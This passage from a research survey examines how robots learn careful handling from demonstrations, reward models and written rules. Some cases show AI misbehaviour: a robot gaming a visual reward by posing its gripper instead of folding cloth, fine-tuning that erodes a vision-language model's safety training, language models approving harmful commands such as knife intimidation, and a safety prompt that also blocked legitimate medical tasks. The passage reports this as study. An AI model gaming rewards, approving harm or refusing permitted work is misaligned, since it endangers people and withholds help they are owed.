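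The same thing happens when developers use the reward to weight demonstrations, as Ma, Sodhani and colleagues did with their real robot. Imagine one gentle recording and one abrupt recording of the glass. Plain behavior cloning gives the gentle one more influence, since it has ten steps and the other has four. With weights of $e^{\tau R}$ and $\tau=1$, each gentle step counts 2.7 times and each abrupt step 12.2 times, for totals of 27 and 49. The abrupt recording now has almost twice the influence of the gentle one. (The size of the effect depends on $\tau$ and on the units of distance, but the direction doesn't.)

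A person's care can even increase the reward for haste. Suppose a person spends two seconds carrying the glass across the room and another two seconds lowering it the last three centimeters. Half of the frames show the lowering, so a reward based on time gives half of the total for those three centimeters. A robot that lets the glass drop through them in a fifth of a second gets that half almost at once. The method assumes that the person was getting to the last frame as fast as she could, so it counts the time she spent being careful as work that the lowering required.

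But the video could in principle support the conclusion that she wanted to avoid something about the abrupt path. If she could have taken that path and chose the gentle one, she accepted six extra steps to avoid it. Let $c$ be the effort each step takes her and $h$ the harm she expected from being abrupt. Her choice makes sense only if $10c<4c+h$, so $h$ must be more than $6c$. This is how economists infer preferences from choices, and it is the best version of the claim that videos reveal what people want. But it requires knowing that she could have taken the abrupt path, and a video of one path doesn't show the alternatives. VIP and TimeRewarder leave out $h$.

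### Matching the motion of objects at each step

A reward can also depend on how objects move on the way to the goal. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) uses videos of people to predict where each point on an object will go next, and rewards the robot when the points move as predicted. Verghese and Atkeson object to counting frames to the goal because people in ordinary videos hesitate and get interrupted. If someone stops for ten seconds to answer a question, every frame before the interruption looks ten seconds further from the goal. A reward based only on the next movement limits the error to the interruption itself.

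For each task, they collected clips with a matching label from Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, another egocentric collection. Existing software outlined the relevant object in each clip and followed a grid of points across the video. The researchers subtracted the average motion of the background to correct for the wearer's head movements. They then trained a model to predict the points' next positions from the image, the current positions and the fraction of the task completed so far. After each attempt by the robot, they compared the predicted movement $\Delta p^{\text{pred}}_i$ of every point $i$ on the object with the observed movement $\Delta p^{\text{obs}}_i$:

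$$r_t=\sum_i \max\!\left(\frac{\Delta p^{\text{pred}}_i\cdot\Delta p^{\text{obs}}_i}{\lVert\Delta p^{\text{pred}}_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta p^{\text{obs}}_i\rVert},\,0\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. It is 1 when the point moves in the predicted direction and 0 when it moves at right angles to it. Taking the maximum with 0 replaces negative values with 0. In practice, the reward was scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

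The robot began with a policy cloned from 10 teleoperated demonstrations. This policy stayed fixed while reinforcement learning trained a second network to add small corrections to its actions. After 100 attempts, which took a little over an hour, the researchers tested each trained policy 20 times. They repeated the procedure three times for each reward.

| Task | Cloned policy alone | Trained with VIP's reward | Trained with motion matching |
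|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Training with VIP's reward made the robot perform worse than it had at the start. In one run on the cloth task, the robot skipped the first corner, moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stopped there. The goal picture showed the gripper above two stacked corners, and moving the gripper into place was enough to make the image more like that picture. In one attempt at the microwave task, the robot missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP gave this some reward, while motion matching gave none because the door had not moved.

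The comparison is somewhat unfair to VIP, which is a single network for any task with a goal picture, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate model for each task. In simulation, with far more practice, the two rewards did about equally well at opening a cabinet, although motion matching still did better on the microwave task. But the failures on the real robot support the idea that a reward should track the object rather than the overall look of the scene.

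This reward can convey more about how people perform a task than a progress reward can. If people lift a glass over the rim of a tray, a robot that drags it through the rim or tilts it moves the glass's points in the wrong directions and earns less, even if the glass ends up in the right place. However, Verghese and Atkeson describe the reward as a model of human preferences, by which they mean how objects tend to move in the videos, so it favors people's habits as well as their caution. The model also predicts an average movement, so it has the same problem with the jug that people pass on both sides.

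The cosine ignores pace too, because it depends only on direction. A glass moves straight down whether a person lowers it or drops it, so both movements match a prediction of "down" perfectly. A reward that also compared the lengths of the movements would distinguish them. In the earlier example, if people move the glass one unit per step, the gentle path has no error, while the abrupt path is off by 1.5 units at each of its four steps, or 6 in total. This reward would therefore favor gentleness, but it would also penalize a robot for moving more slowly than people do, which robots often have to. The developers would need to decide how much of the human pace to require.

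Some implementation details also discourage slow movement. When rewards ranged from 0 to 1, the robot kept moving the object to earn more reward instead of finishing the task, which would have ended the attempt. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from every reward, which makes the reward for each step negative unless the match is perfect. If the robot matches the predicted direction with a score of 0.8 at every step, the total reward is −2 for the gentle path and −0.8 for the abrupt one. If the robot pauses to check its grip, the object doesn't move, so the reward is presumably −1 for each step of the pause. The researchers also removed nearly motionless frames from the training clips to get rid of duplicates, so the model saw few examples of people holding an object still. Finally, only the relevant object counts toward the reward, so a robot moving a glass to a shelf can still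 score perfectly if it knocks over a vase on the way.

### Reward models that take an instruction

The most widely applicable rewards now come from vision-language models (VLMs), which generate text in response to questions about images and video. A user types an instruction and the model scores a video of the robot's attempt, so the user needs neither a goal image nor a separate model for each task. Part of the model's information about the task comes from the text and images in its pretraining data rather than from videos of people performing tasks.

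Some developers use an existing VLM without further training. At each moment of an attempt, *TOPReward* (2026) asks the VLM whether the robot has completed the task, based on the evidence so far, and uses the probability that the answer is "true" as the score (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, 2026). Others train the VLM to give rewards. *RoboReward* (2026) presents a model that rates the progress at the end of an attempt from 1 to 5, based on video of the whole attempt. Its average error was 0.665 points, the lowest of 22 models. GPT-5 mini came close at 0.691, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, came 11th at 0.906. But a single rating at the end gives the robot little guidance during the attempt. In Verghese and Atkeson's simulated microwave task, *RoboReward*'s model did better than a plain signal of success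 or failure but worse than every reward that scored each step.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) has the largest training set, with over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people from Epic Kitchens and other sources. As in TimeRewarder, the model learns to treat elapsed time in a successful recording as progress, so frame $t$ of $T$ has a progress of $t/T$. It also learns to choose the better of two recordings, which allows training on failed attempts, where progress is hard to define. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative in each kind of experiment.

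Liang and colleagues taught a model by comparing pairs of recordings, and they chose the better recording in each pair automatically instead of asking people. Their rules ranked a success above a failure, more progress above less, the instructed task above a different one, and a normal video above one that they had partly reversed. None of these rules separates a gentle success from a rough one at the same task, because both count as fully complete. The rules do rank a success that cracks a glass above a careful attempt that runs out of time. A person could pick the gentler of two successes, so human choices look like a good way to teach a model about manner.

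Such models may not judge even progress reliably. According to *D&A* (2026), existing methods often report progress that didn't happen in failed attempts, partly because they assume that a video shows a success. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction can change the reward for an identical attempt. *D&A* proposes having the VLM describe what happens in the video and define success in words before giving a score. A user could presumably add to that definition that the glass must be intact and the rest of the shelf undisturbed. The caution would then come from the written definition, and the video would be used only to check whether the attempt met it.

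How developers apply a reward model also affects what it can penalize. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes experiments that turn Robometer's output into a yes-or-no reward. Once the estimated probability of success passes 0.85, the developers treat the task as finished and discard the remaining frames. If the estimate passes 0.85 while a glass is standing on a shelf, and the glass then topples over the edge, the fall doesn't reduce the reward.

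### Whether these rewards notice damage

No published test appears to measure whether the reward models of 2025 and 2026 lower their scores when a robot succeeds but damages or spills something or disturbs other objects. Zhang and colleagues' survey sorts existing benchmarks by whether they test that the score tracks progress, holds up under new conditions, or helps the robot learn or make decisions. None of these categories is about damage or care.

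There are reasons to expect poor results. Zhang and colleagues warn that many models sample frames too sparsely to catch slight movements of an object, an unstable grasp or the first moments of a failing contact. Robometer's training videos have eight frames each, so the frames of a 30-second attempt can be about four seconds apart. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of robot policies, includes a successful attempt in which a spike in contact force ends within one control step. A camera might not show such a spike at any frame rate. In another successful attempt, the robot moves a bystander object, which stays out of place until the end. A reward model could detect that in the final frame if it were trained to penalize it.

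Zhang and colleagues also note that time-based rewards do not reliably distinguish slow but useful work, such as careful alignment, from doing nothing. They recommend adding force and touch sensors, and observe that human annotators can judge things that elapsed time and object positions don't capture, including whether a contact was acceptable. But detailed annotation is expensive, which is why developers started using time-based rewards.

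The closest existing test is older and concerns general-purpose VLMs, not reward models. For *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 175 videos of household tasks, many of which show a task completed in an undesirable way. In one, a robot hands someone scissors with the points toward the person. In another, it forces open a cabinet door and may damage the hinge. For safety, people performed the tasks in most of the videos, using a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot gripper. The researchers asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, to list anything undesirable in each video.

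GPT-4V found 69% of the problems that human annotators had marked, and 62% of its criticisms were valid. Most of the invalid ones described events that weren't in the video. When Guan and colleagues told it which of the events it mentioned had happened, more than 98% of its remaining criticisms were valid, and it still found almost as many problems. So the model could already predict fairly well what people would object to, and its main weakness was recognizing what had happened in the video. Newer models are probably better at this. For problems that are hard to put into words, such as how forcefully a robot opens a door, Guan and colleagues suggest asking for comparisons between two videos.

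Using such a critic as a reward would be harder than using it to review videos. A critic that misses 31% of problems is still useful to an engineer, who can fix the problems it catches. But a robot that practices against it for thousands of attempts loses points only for those problems, so training does not discourage a rough shortcut that the critic misses.

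## The view that norms must be stated: what text supplies and demonstrations lack

A model that can list what is wrong in a household video has presumably learned much of this from text, because people often write about scissors, hot pans and small children. Supporters of the third view think that norms must come from text or from explicit constraints that engineers write. They think a robot can learn how to move a glass from demonstrations, but needs words to learn where and when it should do so.

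### What fifty recordings leave open

If the operator keeps the glass well away from the shelf's edge in all fifty recordings, several rules fit: keep glasses away from edges, stand them next to other glasses, or put them wherever the arm reaches most easily. These rules give different results when the only free space is at the edge, and the recordings aren't enough to determine which rule is right. Each recording shows a place where the glass may go, but not why the operator avoided other places.

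She could settle the matter by saying, "Keep glasses away from the edge, because the baby might pull them down." This rules out a placement that never occurs in the recordings. From the reason, a listener can also infer that the rule covers kettles and knives, and that it no longer applies once the baby has gone home.

Written accounts also cover accidents that nobody would film for a robot. Hospitals, for example, record how children get scalded. Even when a video includes a mistake, it may end before any harm occurs. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that breaking a common-sense safety rule often does no harm until much later. A glass left at the edge of a table may not fall until hours after the recording ends.

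According to the same paper, it is infeasible to list all the common-sense rules a household robot would need. Developers who favor stated norms therefore rely on language models, which have learned from far more text than a team of engineers could write. Language models also learn by imitation. They are trained to predict what people wrote, including bad advice, so frequency affects them too. But unlike a video, which shows where someone put the glass, a sentence can state that another placement would be wrong. A model trained on such sentences can learn to distinguish what people usually do from what they consider acceptable. Getting it to act on that distinction takes further training or rules in its prompt.

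### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind put such rules in a prompt for AutoRT, a system that ran 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. According to Teknófilo's *Google entrena a su IA con reglas inspiradas*, a "Robot Constitution" barred the language model that assigned the robots' tasks from choosing any that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Separately, a robot stopped if the force on its joints passed a set threshold, and people could shut it down with a physical switch. The written rules were so blunt that a kitchen robot following them could do little, since it would have to avoid people, knives and appliances.

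Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, produced more detailed constitutions automatically. They started with frames from videos that robots and people with head-mounted cameras had recorded during everyday tasks. Because these frames showed nothing dangerous, they had a vision-language model suggest ways to make each scene precarious, such as putting a chainsaw on the table or a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change. The model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad instructions. For example, grasping the chainsaw to cut off a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a butler clearing the dinner table. Other scenarios came from hospital injury reports.

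In the resulting benchmark, ASIMOV, models judge whether an instruction is undesirable in its context, or which of two actions is unsafe or preferable. With the best generated constitution, a model agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with a human-written constitution or none. Automatically amending the rules to add nuance raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%, and tended to make the rules more general. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend a single constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ. They argue that the main advantage of a written constitution is that people can read and change it, which is much harder with the parameters of a cloned policy.

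At an agreement rate of 84.3%, the model's answers still differ from people's on about one instruction in six. The rules and the test questions also came from the same process, which may favor the generated constitutions over the human-written ones. The test only requires a model to answer yes or no or pick one of two actions, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can determine how far to keep a knife from someone's hand.

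*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of the benchmark, which adds generated videos and tests whether models respect the physical limits of a particular robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, summarizes the results. Models understood danger better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about what a specific robot body could safely do. Small models that can run on the robot itself did worse than large ones in the cloud. These are serious weaknesses for a robot that has to recognize danger through its own cameras.

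### How close is too close

Stated norms tend to leave out the numbers needed for careful handling. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) gives "not pouring coffee too fast" as an example of a safety requirement that low-level limits can't capture. But the phrase doesn't specify a speed, and people seldom write down how many centimeters to leave between a full cup and a laptop.

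The best reply to the third view rests on the same tacit knowledge that supports imitation. Someone carrying a cup past a laptop shows how much room to leave. Engineers can set numerical limits instead, either as a cut-off like AutoRT's limit on joint force or as a constraint in reinforcement learning, but a force limit high enough for opening a jar would let the robot crush an egg. An obvious compromise is to use text to specify which things are dangerous together and demonstrations to show how much room they need.

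### Seven videos and a language model

Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, built a system on this compromise. They wanted a robot carrying one object past another to leave about as much room as a person would. They score each situation by its viability $v$:

$$v(d,\phi)=P(\hat d<d\mid \text{safe},\phi)\;P(\text{safe}\mid\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the two objects, $d$ is the distance in question, and $\hat d$ is the distance between the objects at a random moment. The first factor, the likelihood, is the share of safe handling that happens closer than $d$. The second, the prior, is the probability that the two objects are safe together regardless of distance. Lower viability means higher risk. Suppose that people carrying water spend 5% of the time within 20 cm of a laptop when they pass one, and 60% when they pass a toolbox. With priors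 of 0.2 for the laptop and 0.9 for the toolbox, the viability at 20 cm is 0.01 for the laptop and 0.54 for the toolbox.

The prior came from a language model, ChatGPT, which listed objects found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, giving 338 categories. It then rated about 60,000 pairs of objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with a reason such as spillage or electrocution. The likelihood came from seven videos, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, of a person moving one object around another on a table. A depth camera recorded the distances between the objects. A small network learned to predict the distribution of these distances from the appearance of the two objects, so what it learned about scissors could extend to shears.

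Even the videos depended partly on words. The researchers told the participant to move the object in a "natural, non-risky way". They also decided that the table posed no risk, presumably because a cup has to come close to a table to be set down on it.

The formula leaves out part of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a situation is safe when the objects are closer than $d$:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid \hat d<d,\phi)=\frac{P(\hat d<d\mid \text{safe},\phi)\;P(\text{safe}\mid\phi)}{P(\hat d<d\mid\phi)}$$

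The denominator, or normalizing term, covers all handling of the two objects, both safe and unsafe:

$$P(\hat d<d\mid\phi)=P(\hat d<d\mid \text{safe},\phi)\,P(\text{safe}\mid\phi)+P(\hat d<d\mid \text{unsafe},\phi)\,P(\text{unsafe}\mid\phi)$$

Recordings of safe handling don't show how close the objects get in unsafe handling. Suppose 10% of safe handling happens within 20 cm and the prior probability that handling is safe is 0.4. If 80% of unsafe handling also happens within 20 cm, the overall probability of being that close is 0.52, and the probability that handling at that distance is safe is about 0.08. If only 15% of unsafe handling happens there, those probabilities are 0.13 and about 0.31. The safe recordings would be identical in both cases. More of them would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't help choose between 0.08 and 0.31.

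Chen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the denominator is the same for every pair of objects. They argue that a robot can move an object anywhere in its workspace, so before considering the task or safety, there is no reason to expect some pairs to be closer together than others. If so, dropping the denominator doesn't change which pair ranks as riskier at a given distance. But the viability is then only a relative score, and someone still has to choose the lowest acceptable value. The researchers set this cut-off at 0.1 in their robot experiments. The videos therefore determined how the robot's clearance varied from one object to another, but its size in centimeters also depended on the cut-off.

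The product also can't be higher than either of its factors. If ChatGPT rates a pair as dangerous, the pair remains risky even if people often bring the two objects close together. If people keep two objects apart, a harmless rating doesn't make the robot bring them closer. Neither source can grant an exception to the other. Chen and colleagues found the simple product overly conservative, so they raised the prior with distance, replacing $P(\text{safe}\mid\phi)$ with

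$$1-e^{-0.5d}\,\bigl(1-P(\text{safe}\mid\phi)\bigr)$$

where $d$ is in meters. This makes little difference on a tabletop. A prior of 0.2 becomes 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.51 at one meter.

Chen and colleagues report that the product matches human judgment better than the likelihood or the prior alone. Their evidence is a set of images that color objects by risk, in which the product generally includes risky objects from both sources. For example, a toy penguin that had appeared with a cup in the demonstrations shows up as risky in both the likelihood and the product. But their numerical tests compare the product only with other systems, so they don't measure how much the text and the videos each contributed.

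In one of these tests, 17 people watched videos of a cup being moved to five places on some shelves and five in a kitchen, and ranked the places by risk. Chen and colleagues report that their risk system chose the same safest and riskiest places as the people in both scenes, for four matches out of four. The "thinking" versions of ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 matched the people in 9 and 6 of 12 answers, respectively. But these models received only two frames from each video, while the risk system received 20. One of the risk system's four matches is also doubtful, because the other models' scores make sense only if people considered the shelf with a notepad safest, and the risk system chose the shelf with stationery.

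The robot experiments are more convincing. A conventional motion planner used the product to set its clearance around objects, and 14 people rated the results of 16 experiments. They also rated a person's teleoperated movements and two policies trained by imitation, a VLA and a diffusion policy.

| Method | Best rating, of 224 | One of the two best ratings, of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with risk field | 134 | 196 |
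| Person teleoperating | 62 | 191 |
| VLA | 13 | 31 |
| Diffusion policy | 14 | 29 |

The planner's motions looked at least as careful as the person's. This supports giving robots an explicit clearance, but it isn't a fair test of imitation, because the two policies were trained on only about 30 demonstrations covering about as many pairs of objects.

### Skills that work equally well for harm

The planner used ChatGPT's ratings directly. Most VLAs have no such step. They start from a model that has learned from text that forks don't belong in power sockets, and their developers hope this knowledge will still affect the VLAs' actions after training on demonstrations. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of simulated scenes that require the same movements. In one pair, the instruction is to put a power bank on a tray in the first scene and on a stove in the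 second.

The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones. One of the models, π0, completed an average of 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. It also reached a point where harm was imminent in 61% of the dangerous attempts, so some of its apparent restraint was lack of skill. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 46.0% of safe trials and 39.6% of dangerous ones. When handing objects to a soft mannequin that stood in for a baby, it completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the dangerous ones.

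This result shows a limit of the support argument. The demonstrators never put a fork into a power strip, but they were never told to, either. A perfect imitator would refuse, as the demonstrators would have, but the trained policies had no examples of refusal and had learned to put an object wherever they were told to.

Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose vision-language model used as a judge, did better at spotting the danger. Given the instruction and camera image, it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every hazard to property, such as throwing away valuables. Chen, Gao and colleagues suggest that training on actions may suppress or bypass safety knowledge that a VLA already has. That is plausible, but the judge was a separate model, so its success doesn't show that the VLAs ever had that knowledge.

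Training the robots to refuse worked much better. The researchers generated recordings in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, starts to approach, and then returns to its resting position. Mixing these equally with the safe demonstrations cut π0's dangerous completions from 33% to 4% in simulation and from 39.6% to 0.4% on the real arm, without reducing its success on safe tasks. So demonstrations can teach a norm if someone has already decided what it prohibits and paired the refusal with words. But the training refusals used the same scenario structure as the tests, so the results are little evidence of how the robots would handle hazards that nobody thought to include. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in tasks where the safe and dangerous versions looked and sounded alike.

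### Putting the rule in the instruction

Developers could also include the safety rule every time they give the robot a task. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, a benchmark that scores safety separately from success, compared three ways of doing this. They trained policies on the same demonstrations with the rule left out, stated in plain language, or written in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must happen when. In the Jar tasks, the robot had to close a jar before lifting it, which in this notation is roughly

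$$\neg\,\text{lifted}\;\;\mathbf{W}\;\;\text{closed}$$

The sign $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathbf{W}$ means that what comes before it must hold until what comes after it becomes true. A robot that never lifts the jar also complies. In the Stack tasks, the robot had to move stacked objects without dropping or toppling any. The results are the share of attempts in which the robot broke no rule, counting only attempts where it touched a relevant object.

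| Task and policy | Rule left out | Plain language | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% |
| Jar, GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack, GR00T N1.6 | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

Every demonstration obeyed the rule, but π0.5 still broke it in 39% of these attempts on the Jar tasks when the rule was not stated. Stating it in plain language helped all three policies on those tasks by 11 to 13 percentage points, so the text contributed something beyond the demonstrations. On the Stack tasks, the effect varied by policy, and π0.5 did worse with the rule in either form.

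The contrast may arise because the order of two actions is easy to put into words, whereas keeping a stack upright depends on control that a sentence can't provide. The tasks differ in other ways too, and Peng, Wang and colleagues caution against attributing the contrast to the greater length of the Stack tasks alone. They tested each policy only with the wording it was trained on, so the results don't show whether a robot would follow a new rule, or stop following an old one when told it no longer applies.

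### Fine-tuning after safety training

Language-model developers train their models for safety before release, and a robot developer who starts from such a model may hope to keep the effects. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) show that further training can easily undo this safety training. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model from Google, on pictures of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model scored the harmfulness of the worst of three answers from 0 to 100.

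The average rose from about 1 to 71 on questions with pictures and reached 41 on text-only questions. When the researchers trained far fewer parameters, the score was 39 with pictures but only about 1 without them, so a text-only safety test would have missed the damage. They also report a score of 39 when only 10% of the training data was harmful, but that figure and its margin of error are identical to those for the smaller number of parameters, so one may be a copying error. Further training on harmless answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

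Recordings of people putting away glasses aren't harmful in this way, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary robot demonstrations erode safety training. Some evidence also suggests that safety knowledge can survive robot-related training. Google DeepMind trained its embodied-reasoning model, which answers questions about physical scenes and helps to plan, partly on ASIMOV examples. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that this model did about as well on safety questions as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. But this doesn't establish that the same knowledge restrains a policy that outputs motor commands, and the policies in HazardArena showed little such restraint.

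### Approving harm and refusing help

Language models don't always apply norms reliably, even when they aren't controlling a robot. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University asked several models to assess commands for a robot in everyday settings. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025). The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, an act that people who use these aids compared to breaking a leg. Several also found it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. Text evidently contains the norm against threatening people with knives, but the models didn't consistently apply it to a robot's task.

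A stricter prompt can reduce helpful behavior as well as harmful behavior. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) asked three models to plan the forces and torques for helpful tasks, such as setting a dislocated wrist or massaging a neck, and for harmful ones, such as breaking the wrist or strangling the neck. They then added Asimov's first law to the prompt, that a robot may not injure a person or allow harm through inaction, with an order to stop if a request might violate it. Harmful plans fell from 53% of responses to 19%, and helpful plans fell from 50% to 38%. In a second experiment on grip force, harmful grasps fell from 67% to under 2%, but helpful ones fell from 91% to 45%.

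The law also gave the models no guidance on how much force to use. On the helpful tasks, adding the law doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average force and reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's by about 30%. Xie and colleagues counted a plan as helpful if its force was large enough, without checking whether it would set a wrist, so even the 38% may be too high. A longer rule could make an exception for medical treatment, but the amount of force would still have to come from another source, such as recordings of a physiotherapist that include touch.

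These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are better at recognizing dangerous requests. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) recommends explicit rules, safety data in training, and checks at several stages, because an ordinary act like pouring hot water becomes dangerous when someone's hand is in the way. Google DeepMind similarly uses a language model to supervise the robot's decisions. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the current supervisor, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of attempts to disguise unsafe commands, compared with 82% for an earlier model. The company also says that Gemini Robotics 2.5, which checks its reasoning for hazards while it acts, increased safe task completion by 43% when people were nearby. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

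The supervisor still has to recognize what is in front of the robot. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes tests by the evaluation company Robocurve. One instruction was to stab the object that wasn't bread, with a baby doll lying next to a baguette. Robots exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of the tests, and in 88% when the researchers blurred the camera images. Blurring doesn't change a robot's rules, so the increase presumably came from robots failing to recognize the situations the rules covered.

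## What the recordings contain and leave out

Even people who want norms stated in words expect demonstrations to supply specific amounts, such as how much room a full cup needs beside a laptop. The demonstrations come from operators working through an interface or from people who know a camera is running. Both conditions change how people handle objects, and developers edit the recordings before training on them.

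### How much slower teleoperation is

People usually take much longer to do a task by teleoperating a robot than with their own hands. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators did six tasks both ways. Teleoperation took 2.57 times as long for simple pick-and-place, and up to 5.33 times as long for tasks like clearing a table or folding clothes. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that teleoperation took about five times as long on average.

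These comparisons change the tool as well as the interface, because a gripper replaces the hand. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion*, Hoxha, Imamovic and colleagues (2026) kept the tool the same. Sixteen people, from novices to eye surgeons, repeatedly steered a surgical instrument to five targets inside a model eye, both by hand and with a pen-like device that controlled a robot holding the same instrument. Everyone reached all five targets both ways without injuring the retina or the lens. But with the robot, they took three times as long, their median speed was a quarter of what it was by hand, and they broke the work into 3.5 times as many separate movements.

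Some of this follows from the device's design. It scales the hand's rotation down by a factor of three, and a button switches between aiming the instrument and pushing it in, so nobody can do both at once. Practice matters too. Completion time and the number of separate movements fell substantially over four trials and were still falling at the end, while the measures that depended on the robot's speed and joint limits changed least. (In a small trial with a humanoid robot, *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), the operator who was used to virtual-reality headsets also finished both tasks faster than the novice.)

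A recording from the eye experiment would show a slow, halting approach to a delicate surface, but the same people reached the same targets by hand about three times as fast and did no harm. The recording alone would make the slowness look like caution.

### Slowness from the interface and slowness by choice

Comparing interfaces on the same task shows how much of the slowness comes from the interface. *DexDirect* (2026) compares a system in which people guide the robot's arm directly by hand with two forms of remote control. Successful attempts took 1.8 times as long with the better remote system as with direct guidance when people unplugged a USB device, and 4.8 times as long when they played Jenga. Direct guidance thus removed nearly 80% of the time spent on Jenga, although an observer would probably have attributed the slow recordings to the care needed to keep the tower from falling.

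*Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) reports a similar result for a worn frame that lets the operator feel the robot's joint torques. On a box-flipping task, operators with this feedback recorded 71% as many demonstrations per minute as people using their own hands. That was 3.3 times the rate without feedback, which works out to about 22% of the rate by hand.

People may also sometimes work slowly by choice. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people teleoperated a robot hand with and without touch feedback, and the feedback raised success on all six tasks by 2 to 16 percentage points. With feedback, they moved an egg and inserted a peg faster but took longer to stack cubes, place fruit and hand objects over. They may have taken the extra time to be careful, since people who can feel a contact can respond to it, or they may have needed it to attend to another signal.

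A rough model shows why a policy can't separate the two. Let $m$ be the time a movement takes by hand without special care, $k$ the factor by which the interface slows it, and $c$ the time the operator adds for safety. The recording contains only the total:

$$T = k\,m + c$$

Suppose an operator takes six seconds to lower a glass, using an interface that triples the time a movement takes. She may be making a two-second movement with no added care ($m=2$, $c=0$), or a one-second movement with three seconds of added care ($m=1$, $c=3$). The images and commands could be identical in both cases, and behavior cloning would then produce the same policy.

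This does no harm while the robot works at the recorded speed, because it copies the operator's care along with everything else. It becomes a problem when developers speed the robot up, either by playing its motions back faster or through RL fine-tuning, which often makes robots faster. At triple speed, the robot lowers the glass in two seconds in both cases. In the first case, a person's hand would take the same time. In the second, removing only the delay caused by the interface would leave four seconds, so the robot lowers the glass in half the time that the operator's caution called for.

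Comparing objects handled through the same interface helps a little in separating caution from the interface's clumsiness. An operator may lower wine glasses more slowly than sponges because she is being careful, or because glasses need more precision and a clumsy interface slows her most where precision matters. A cleaner test would be to have her move the same lidded cup full and empty, telling her each time which it is.

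### Working without touch

Demonstrations can also be rougher because the operator can't feel what the robot touches. In *Glovity* (2025), people used a robot hand to turn a page, with and without feedback about the force at its fingertips. Excessive force stopped the robot 4 times with the feedback and 11 times without it. Participants who lacked the feedback couldn't see whether the fingertip was pressing on the page, so they often pressed too hard. Filtering for success would discard those 11 attempts but keep any in which someone pressed almost hard enough to stop the robot.

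*HapCompass* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on trained policies as well as on demonstrations. The operator wears a small vibrating motor on a finger, and the motor rotates to show the direction of the force on the gripper. Two experienced operators used the device to insert a fragile wooden key into a tight lock and a USB plug into a port. Four beginners used it to push a stick of uncooked spaghetti through rice, around blocks they couldn't see. Directional feedback raised success rates, shortened the task and lowered the maximum contact force compared with sight alone or plain vibration. In a preliminary test, policies trained on demonstrations recorded with directional feedback also succeeded more often and had lower peak forces.

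That is the most direct evidence here that what the operator feels affects how gently the robot later acts, though it comes from very few people. The operators were also both gentler and faster, which is another reason not to treat slowness as a measure of care.

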